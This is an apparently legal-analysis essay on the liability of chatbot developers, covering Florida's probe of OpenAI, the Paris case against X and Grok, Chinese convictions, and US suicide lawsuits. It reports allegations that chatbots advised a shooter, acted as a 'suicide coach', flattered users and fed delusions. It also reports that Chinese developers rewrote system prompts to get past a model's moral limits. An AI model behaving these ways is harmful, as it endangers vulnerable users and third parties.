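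The failure-to-prevent offences don't require the prosecutor to find a guilty mind at the top of the company. Parliament created the first for bribery in 2010 and later added tax evasion and fraud. A company escapes conviction by proving that its procedures were reasonable (for bribery, "adequate"). None of these offences covers a chatbot that helps a user commit a crime, because a user isn't an associated person and doesn't normally act for the developer's benefit. A legislature could create an offence that did. It would work much like the negligence rule, with the same difficulty of predicting what a court will consider reasonable. For the existing offences, the British government reduces that difficulty by publishing guidance on good procedures.

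### Florida and OpenAI

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He had begun a civil investigation earlier that month. Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, which ammunition to use with it and when to go to campus to encounter more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs to see whether the app "aided, abetted or advised" a crime, according to the Associated Press's *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

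In the Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The remark leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is proving a guilty mind. If a person had given those answers, the state would have to show that the person guessed what they were for and wanted to help, rather than mistaking the questions for a hobbyist's. The state can't ask that about ChatGPT, so it has to find someone at OpenAI with the guilty mind or some other theory of corporate guilt. Law360 reported that Uthmeier was considering charges against the corporation and would decide after seeing the evidence.

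OpenAI denied responsibility. Kate Waters, a spokesperson, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Public availability is not a complete defence, since someone who passes on information can be guilty as an accomplice even if the killer could have looked it up, but it does make it harder to argue that the answers contributed much. Waters' denial of encouragement is more useful to OpenAI, because the standard jury instructions require the speaker to have said something intended to help the crime.

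According to WPTV, a Florida television station, OpenAI also said that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, then found an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police. If that is right, and nobody at the company had looked at the account before the attack, the state cannot point to an employee who knew of the plan. Its best remaining argument would be that managers recklessly released a product they knew gave such advice. The subpoenas focus on training and policies, which fits that theory. The state would still face the objection that the gunman, not the managers, chose to kill.

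In 1999, Florida state prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech, an aircraft-maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a 1996 airliner crash that killed 110 people. Its workers had mishandled the oxygen generators that caught fire on board. The case ended in 2001, when SabreTech pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste charge and agreed to donate $500,000. It was a considerably stronger case than the one against OpenAI, because employees had signed off on work they hadn't done and the deaths didn't involve a separate killer.

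Six days after opening the investigation, Uthmeier widened it to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The state has charged the roommate of one of them with two counts of first-degree murder (WUSF, 2026). *Florida AG probes ChatGPT's role in USF student killings* (Axios, 2026) describes court filings in which prosecutors say the roommate asked ChatGPT on 13 April what happens if someone is "put in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster". The students went missing three days later. Prosecutors say he then asked about guns and vehicle identification, and on 19 April whether Apple would know who a phone's new user was.

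These exchanges support a different accusation than the exchanges about the university shooting do. Many of his questions concerned disposing of a body and the risk of detection, so the logs may be better evidence of his own planning than of any help from ChatGPT. A question asked before the deaths also raises the issue of whether the developer should have noticed it and warned someone. Criminal law rarely punishes a failure to report, and a rule that did would require OpenAI to monitor its users closely.

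OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. The statute doesn't limit federal criminal law, but it overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's replies count as other people's content, which is difficult to argue because its own model generated them.

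On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed legislation to create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes the target as products that "aid or abet" crimes. But Florida already criminalizes aiding and abetting, and corporations can already be held criminally liable there. The proposal is hard to explain unless Uthmeier doubts that existing law covers a company whose product helped someone commit a crime when nobody at the company intended it to. If he charges OpenAI, its lawyers will presumably cite the proposal in the company's defense.

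More charitably, prosecutors often ask for a clearer statute while believing that they could win under the old one, and a specific offence would warn developers in advance, which the general law on accomplices hardly does. But a new offence couldn't apply retroactively to either set of killings, and it would change little about future safety if the state still had to prove that somebody at the company knew. If the offence had neither that requirement nor a defence of reasonable precautions, a developer could commit a crime by releasing a model as safe as anyone knows how to build.

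Uthmeier's investigation was still under way when he made the proposal (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). His most aggressive move by the end of September was in the civil suit he had filed in June, where he asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) mentions possible criminal charges only as the subject of the earlier probe. The civil suit has a lower standard of proof and could produce an immediate order, so the criminal investigation may matter most as a threat.

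### Paris, X and Grok

The Paris investigation began with suspected manipulation of X's recommendation algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data, and later extended to the chatbot Grok. When French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, prosecutors were also investigating Holocaust denial by Grok and its sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which relays a Deutsche Welle report. In *Elon Musk* (2026), a profile of the lead prosecutor, Noude lists the more serious suspected offences as complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, violations of privacy through sexual deepfakes, and denial of crimes against humanity. Authorities in several other countries also took action over Grok's images.

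The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's managers "in fact and in law". To attribute an offence to a company under French law, prosecutors must identify a representative whose acts count as the company's, and the phrase covers both the person who held the title and the person who held the power. Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended, but the prosecutor's office told the news agency AFP that this was no obstacle to the investigation.

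On 7 May the office announced a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place X Corp, xAI, its parent company X.AI Holdings, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation (*mise en examen*) is a status between being a suspect and being charged in the American sense. A judge may impose it only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the suspect took part in an offence. The suspect then gains access to the case file and can ask for witnesses and expert reports, while the judge can require bail or restrict travel. This stage often lasts for years.

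According to Reuters, if Musk ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation. A warrant would complicate his travel in Europe, but the United States wouldn't necessarily extradite him to France. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and denying the Holocaust is legal in the United States.

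Some of the suspected offences would be much harder to prove than others. For images that users upload, X can invoke the European rule that protects a host with no active role in choosing or approving the content. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relays unconfirmed press reports that some French magistrates want to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead, which could expose it to much heavier penalties and even to blocking in France. Prosecutors may not need that theory for Grok's images, since xAI's own model produced them, but they would still need to show that someone in senior management knew what Grok was making and let it continue. Public complaints help show this, because a manager who keeps a feature running after the press has shown what it does can't easily claim ignorance. The strongest evidence may therefore concern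 the days after the first reports rather than the launch.

The prosecutors' motives have become part of the dispute. Musk called the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation" in July 2025, and X repeated the accusation after the search. The lead prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office. In her book *Cybercombattante*, scheduled for publication on 2 September 2026, she recounts her conflict with Musk and calls for judges to place him under formal investigation, according to Noude. Reflecting on the pressures of such cases, Brousse writes that she has "far more to lose than to gain".

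French prosecutors have a statutory duty of impartiality, and the defence can quote a book that argues for action against a named suspect in a pending case. But the book isn't evidence that the suspicions are unfounded, and the decision now belongs to the investigating judges rather than Brousse. The damage is probably greatest outside the courtroom, among Musk's followers, who were already inclined to see a political campaign.

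Noude adds that on 17 March Brousse sent two reports to American authorities, one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, about possible market manipulation. A foreign criminal inquiry can thus create legal work for a company at home even if no foreign court rules against it.

### Telegram as the precedent

Brousse had already led the investigation of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport outside Paris in August 2024. According to Noude, Telegram was then ignoring French investigators' official requests despite child abuse material on its channels. Four days after the arrest, judges placed Durov under formal investigation, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. The suspected offences included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions as part of an organised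 group, which carries up to ten years in prison, and refusing to give the authorities information.

The second offence, refusing a lawful request, matters most for AI companies. To convict Durov of it, the state has to show the request and the refusal, whereas convicting him of complicity in a drug sale requires proof that he knowingly helped. *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, treats his refusal to cooperate as perhaps the main accusation. A prosecutor who wanted to discipline an AI developer might also find it easier to demand chat logs and punish a refusal than to prove that anyone meant the model to cause harm.

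Telegram changed its behaviour long before any trial. In September 2024, a month after the arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. By Telegram's count, it met 14 such requests from the United States in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 by the end of the year. Durov said that the policy was largely old and that more authorities had begun sending their requests to the right place. That may explain some of the rise, but the timing strongly suggests that the arrest also had an effect.

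Telegram's cooperation has limits. Durov has said that the company would sooner leave France than meet certain official demands, and has warned against giving the French government access to encrypted chats, according to *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции* (Петров, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster. The judges lifted his travel ban in November 2025. They questioned him for a fourth time on 8 July 2026, for more than six hours, and his lawyers said afterwards that nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence for the accusations. The state obtained much of the cooperation it wanted within weeks, but after more than two years no court has ruled on the accusations.

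### Prison sentences in China

The developers of Alien Chat have already been through a trial and an appeal. They launched the app in June 2023 to offer young people intimate companionship and emotional support from AI characters. It ran on a language model developed abroad. When the developers were arrested in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $500,000), according to *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (扬子晚报 [Yangtze Evening Post], 2026). Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 of the chats (29 per cent) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users.

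In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and another to eighteen months for making obscene material for profit. Both appealed. The appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026, partly to consider whether it needed experts to explain the technology, and heard the case again in May. In a final judgment on 3 December, it upheld both sentences but changed the offence to making *and distributing* obscene material for profit (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News).

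Officials disagreed about the offence from the beginning. Police opened a case against one developer for illegal use of information networks but detained him for making obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for both offences and for distributing obscene material, then charged him only with distribution. The district court convicted him of making the material, and the appeal court restored the distribution offence. Selling obscene material was plainly illegal in China, so the developers could have expected legal trouble, but they could hardly have predicted which offence would apply.

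The disagreement arises because it is unclear who makes a chatbot's output. The user types the request and the model writes the reply, so the developer might seem only to supply a tool. The district court relied mainly on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. It found that the defendants had written and rewritten this prompt to get past the model's moral limits so it could keep producing obscene replies.

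A second Chinese court explained this reasoning more fully in a case from Yuyao, in Zhejiang province. Six people led by a former AI programmer at a large games company had built a service that sold erotic chats and pictures. It generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output, according to Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). All six received prison terms of 37 to 46 months, and none appealed.

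One of the Yuyao judges, Zhu Zhanglin, added that courts should allow for how easily AI produces material in bulk. Chinese law makes punishment for obscene material depend partly on quantity, and a threshold meant for people copying videos is a poor measure of seriousness when a model can produce thousands of pictures with little effort. According to 法治日报, Zhu would also distinguish private exchanges from public distribution. American courts face the same problem of keeping penalties proportionate when they count violations of a consumer statute.

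Like the Chinese defendants, OpenAI writes its model's instructions and builds the framework in which users act, but that control over the output would not be enough to convict it in Florida. The Chinese defendants used their control to remove safeguards and sell the result, and their prompts showed what they wanted the model to do. When a developer tries to stop its model from helping killers and fails, its records show that it tried to prevent the harm. Criminal law gives developers a clear reason not to disable safeguards on purpose, but much less reason to improve safeguards that are too weak, unless a prosecutor can show that someone in charge knew how weak they were.

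## Damages suits by injured users and families

A developer that tried and failed to make its model safe faces little risk under criminal law. It can still lose a damages suit, because an injured user or bereaved family does not have to prove that anyone meant harm. American families have been suing chatbot companies since October 2024. By 1 December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

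Two cases have shaped the argument so far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case that ended in a settlement, produced the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. *Raine v. OpenAI*, pending in California, depends more on whether ChatGPT's design was defective and whether it caused a death.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure. One of her claims was strict product liability, which applies only if the app is a product. If it is a service, a plaintiff has to prove negligence instead.

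Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. They have been even more reluctant to treat information as one. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, because the mistake was in the book's ideas. The same court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because pilots use it as a tool, like a compass. A chatbot partly resembles both, since people use it as a tool and it produces text.

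On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's suit proceed. According to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, she treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content concerned its design. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those flaws. She drew on a 2022 Florida ruling about the ride-hailing app Lyft. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the claim in that case as concerning the app's design, not any message it carried.

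That distinction works well for age checks but badly for the model itself. If a company trains a model to agree with its users, a plaintiff can call the resulting flattery a design choice, while the company can call it an expression of ideas. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly aim their complaints at guardrails, default settings, the handling of emergencies and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute about a product. In *Gavalas*, a father blames Google's Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide. Google argued in a motion to dismiss that a chatbot's constantly changing output is not a suitable target for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

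The *Garcia* ruling decided rather little, though it has changed the advice lawyers give. Lena Kempe, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), calls it "a complete game-changer". The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where, as The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether she could win. Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. In July 2025 she declined to let the defendants take the legal questions to an appeal court early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The companies settled on private terms in January 2026, a date given in AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Other judges do not have to follow it.

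Conway also let the claims against Google continue, on the theories that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had aided the wrongdoing. Kempe advises cloud companies and model suppliers to respond with contracts that forbid clients to use their models for high-risk purposes such as mental health and require clients to cover any resulting damages. A supplier that enforces such a ban may prevent some harm, but if it only collects promises of reimbursement from start-ups that could never pay, the judgment-proof problem returns.

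### Defective designs and missing warnings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on seven grounds, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT went from homework assistant to "suicide coach" over several months while "functioning exactly as designed".

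California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. One is the consumer-expectation test, which requires them to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The Raines have a decent argument for using it, because most jurors have probably used a chatbot and a parent would hardly expect a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide. OpenAI can reply that the safety of a language model is a question for experts.

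Under the alternative, the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the cost and feasibility of a safer design and any drawbacks it would have for users. California's rule is unusual in that once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Strict liability for a design is therefore less strict than in the economic model. Under the risk-benefit test, a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost should owe nothing, just as under negligence, and it faces the same uncertainty about the standard. Only the consumer-expectation test comes close to making a developer pay regardless of how careful it was.

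The Raines' best evidence that a safer design was feasible may be OpenAI's handling of copyright. They allege that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily call the safer design infeasible. It can still argue that blocking would harm users much more in this setting. A user who can't get song lyrics loses very little, whereas a chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would also cut off novelists, nurses, grieving relatives and people who have nobody else to talk to.

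The lawyers who asked to coordinate the San Francisco cases list further alleged defects that all the cases share: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, pressure to keep the conversation going and availability at any hour. Several of these are also reasons people like the product. The flattery allegation is probably the most dangerous for OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in seven suits from November 2025, four of them over suicides, claim the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

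A design defect is harder to prove in a language model than in a car. Every car of a given model has its fuel tank in the same place, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same message, and its answer may depend on months of earlier conversation. The plaintiffs' experts would have to show that the chatbot tends to give harmful answers, ideally by running many similar conversations with and without the proposed safeguard. They would need the version the victim used, which the company may have retired.

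A claim for failure to warn avoids much of this work. The family has to show that the company knew or could have known of a danger, that it didn't warn users adequately, and that a warning would have made a difference. A note that ChatGPT can make mistakes gives parents no warning that a child may come to depend on it. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, asserted the third point when he told reporters that if his son had known of a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it". But a developer can meet this claim by adding a warning without changing the model, so the claim gives developers a rather weak incentive to make the model safer.

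### When a person's own act comes between

OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. In a November 2025 filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described several years of suicidal thoughts before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms.

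In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The courts have long treated suicide as a special case. A California appeal court held in 1960 that someone who negligently causes a mental condition is liable if the condition creates an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the victim understood the act and could have refrained. The state's supreme court ruled in 1988 that church pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI's lawyers can compare ChatGPT to the pastors, and the families can answer that OpenAI, unlike the pastors, designed a commercial product to win the user's confidence.

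OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them would have died whether or not chatbots existed, so a death after such a conversation is weak evidence on its own that the chatbot caused it. But the families have a word-for-word record of the victim's use of the product, which smokers suing tobacco companies never had. The 100 referrals to help support OpenAI's defence, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation.

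Users who followed bad medical advice may find it easier to prove causation. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly drew up for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A patient who takes advice to get well has not chosen the harm, so the company can't point to a deliberate act by the patient that breaks the causal link.

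People injured by a chatbot user's violence face an obstacle in suing the developer, because the user's crime directly caused their injuries. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in August 2026, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross 2026). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the same attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

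The families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have a stronger claim on that point. In seven federal suits, they allege that OpenAI failed to report the attacker even though her account had earlier been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Since 1976, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. Criminal law already gives chatbot companies a reason not to monitor users, and a court would strengthen that reason if it extended the therapists' duty to them. The families' second claim, that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't challenge the shooter, would not discourage monitoring.

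Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts may therefore judge the same conversations differently.

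Most of these suits ask for money after the harm, but a court can occasionally step in earlier. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend and that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she was certain he would return to the chatbot. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

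### Section 230 and free speech

A plaintiff who can prove a defect and causation still loses if federal law bars the claim. As in a criminal case, a developer invoking Section 230 would have to present its own model's replies as other people's content. The statute's wording makes that harder, because it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information. The protection fits better when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Conway did not address Section 230 in *Garcia*, and Kempe thinks that calling an app a product could weaken the defence in later cases.

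Courts had already allowed some suits against platforms despite the statute. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed the user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed crash. The parents who sued objected to Snap's own design, and their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

Free speech is the more serious obstacle. Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and a later court might well hold that the output itself is speech. The Supreme Court has protected video games, whose characters also respond to what the player does. And a developer that trains a model to take a certain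 tone is making something like an editorial choice.

A finding that a chatbot's output is speech would not end the case. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court considered the conviction of a man who had posed online as a nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not for encouraging or advising one. If judges drew the same line for chatbots, a developer could be liable for practical instructions but not for bleak philosophical remarks. It would hurt the Habib family's case more than the Raines', because the Habibs' suit rests largely on what they call "dark philosophical statements".

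Trial courts have reached different results on false statements by chatbots. OpenAI won *Walters* in Georgia in 2025, but in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed over sexual-assault accusations that its chatbot had allegedly invented, according to Claims Journal (2026). The results differ partly because the Georgia judge ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas the Delaware judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true.

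### Discovery and the wait for a jury

After a suit survives these objections, discovery begins, and the families can demand test results, internal warnings and messages between executives. Harshita Ganesh, a lawyer whose article eDiscovery Today (2026) summarises, compares the San Francisco cases to the tobacco litigation, in which companies' own documents did them enormous damage. Kempe tells developers to record their safety tests because the records are a crucial defence. Ramakrishnan's worry about discovery is a reason against keeping them, since the same records would show a jury every problem the company found and did not fix. Whether the records help a developer more than they hurt it probably depends on what it does with its test results.

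Discovery can be hard on families too. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, presumably to find witnesses to other causes of his distress.

Litigation is also slow. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve suits from across California, including *Raine*, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination spares families from repeating the same disputes over documents and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, while each family keeps its own claim for damages. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines, who had filed before most of the others, opposed it. Murphy froze the cases and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. In August, six months later, that judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco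 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, is now also a defendant.

In December 2026, the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expected them to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In such litigation, the judge usually picks a few representative cases for early trials, and both sides use the verdicts to decide how much to settle the rest for. *Garcia* ended before that point. A private settlement makes one company pay, but other developers can't learn from it which design choices would make them liable.

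### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google

The closest a jury has come to ruling on these theories was in a trial about social media. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., blamed Instagram and YouTube for depression and other harm that began in childhood. Her lawyers targeted features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications rather than the posts and videos themselves. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

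On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, which brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. New Mexico won a separate case against Meta the same week.

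The jury never considered product liability because the trial court had held that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which also notes that other California courts have ruled differently. The federal judge overseeing a parallel group of cases considered how a feature functions rather than whether it is tangible, and on that basis allowed negligent design claims, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The verdict means that even if OpenAI won the argument about products and services, the suits would not end. The families would lose strict liability and the reversed burden of proof, but they could still claim negligence, which was enough to win in Los Angeles.

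Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, so its share of the damages equals about eleven minutes of revenue. But McGuireWoods counted more than 2,200 active federal cases in February 2026, and at $6 million each they would cost $13 billion. This estimate is crude, since the cases vary widely and the companies would win some. Still, it helps explain why a modest verdict can matter to a company, and why Meta might have wanted to settle with the states five months later.

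K.G.M.'s case also suggests that causation is less of a barrier than defendants hope. The companies emphasised her other troubles, but the jury still found that their platforms were a substantial factor in her harm. However, she was alive to testify. In a suicide case, jurors have to reconstruct the victim's state of mind from chat logs, and appeal courts may look more closely at whether the death was the victim's own act. A jury can at least divide the blame, as one in Miami did when it held Tesla one-third responsible for a crash involving its driver-assistance software.

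### Europe's new product-liability rules

The European Union is about to answer the question before Judge Schulman by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software as a product, whether it is installed or used online. The preamble names developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

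European courts may still face a version of the American argument about ideas and design. The preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare its chatbot to the column. The comparison is probably weak, because the column was a fixed text and a chatbot is a working system, but no court has yet had to decide.

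A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, property damage and lost personal data. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is a medically recognised condition.

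The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim has shown a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically produces. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

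Companies also have defences. They can avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when they released the product. This defence is unavailable if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary one, while the software was under their control. They also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. AI developers will surely invoke it, since nobody fully understands how their models work. It should rarely help them in cases about a model's flattery or users' dependence on it, because researchers have described both in print for years. A court may reduce damages for the victim's own fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. The rule on third parties would matter a great deal to the survivors of a shooting.

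Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a family can't enforce the directive against a private company. Dates will also cause disputes. ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022, so the new rules apply to it only if a later version counts as a new or substantially modified product. A major new model presumably does, but a minor update may not.

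The European Commission had meant to pair the directive with an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The proposal covered claims based on fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments and parliament. Some governments and companies thought the new product rules and the EU's AI Act made it redundant. Axel Voss, the member of parliament responsible for the text, blamed the withdrawal on pressure from industry. Each country's own fault law still governs harms that the product rules don't cover, such as discrimination by a hiring system or purely financial loss.

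### One teenager under two systems

Suppose a 15-year-old girl with a history of mild depression starts using a chatbot in early 2027. The developer, a large company, released the model that January. Over eight months she comes to talk to the chatbot every night. It often suggests a helpline, but it also agrees that her parents don't understand her and encourages her to keep the conversations secret. She attempts suicide and survives with a lasting injury and a diagnosis of severe depression. Suppose also that Germany has put the directive into force on time.

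| Step | California | Germany under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service | Disputed; negligence remains available if the chatbot is a service | Software is a product, but the developer may argue that the harm came from information |
| Defect | Consumer expectations, or risks against benefits with the burden on the developer | The safety a person is entitled to expect, with presumptions in some cases |
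| Evidence | Broad discovery, running in both directions | Disclosure by court order, limited to what is necessary and proportionate |
| Causation | Substantial factor, more likely than not | Near-certainty by default; likelihood is enough if proof is excessively difficult |
| Her own act | May break the causal link or reduce the award | May reduce or exclude the award |
| Other defences | Section 230 and the First Amendment | State of scientific knowledge; defect absent at release |
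| Damages | A jury sets them and can add punitive damages | A judge sets compensation only |

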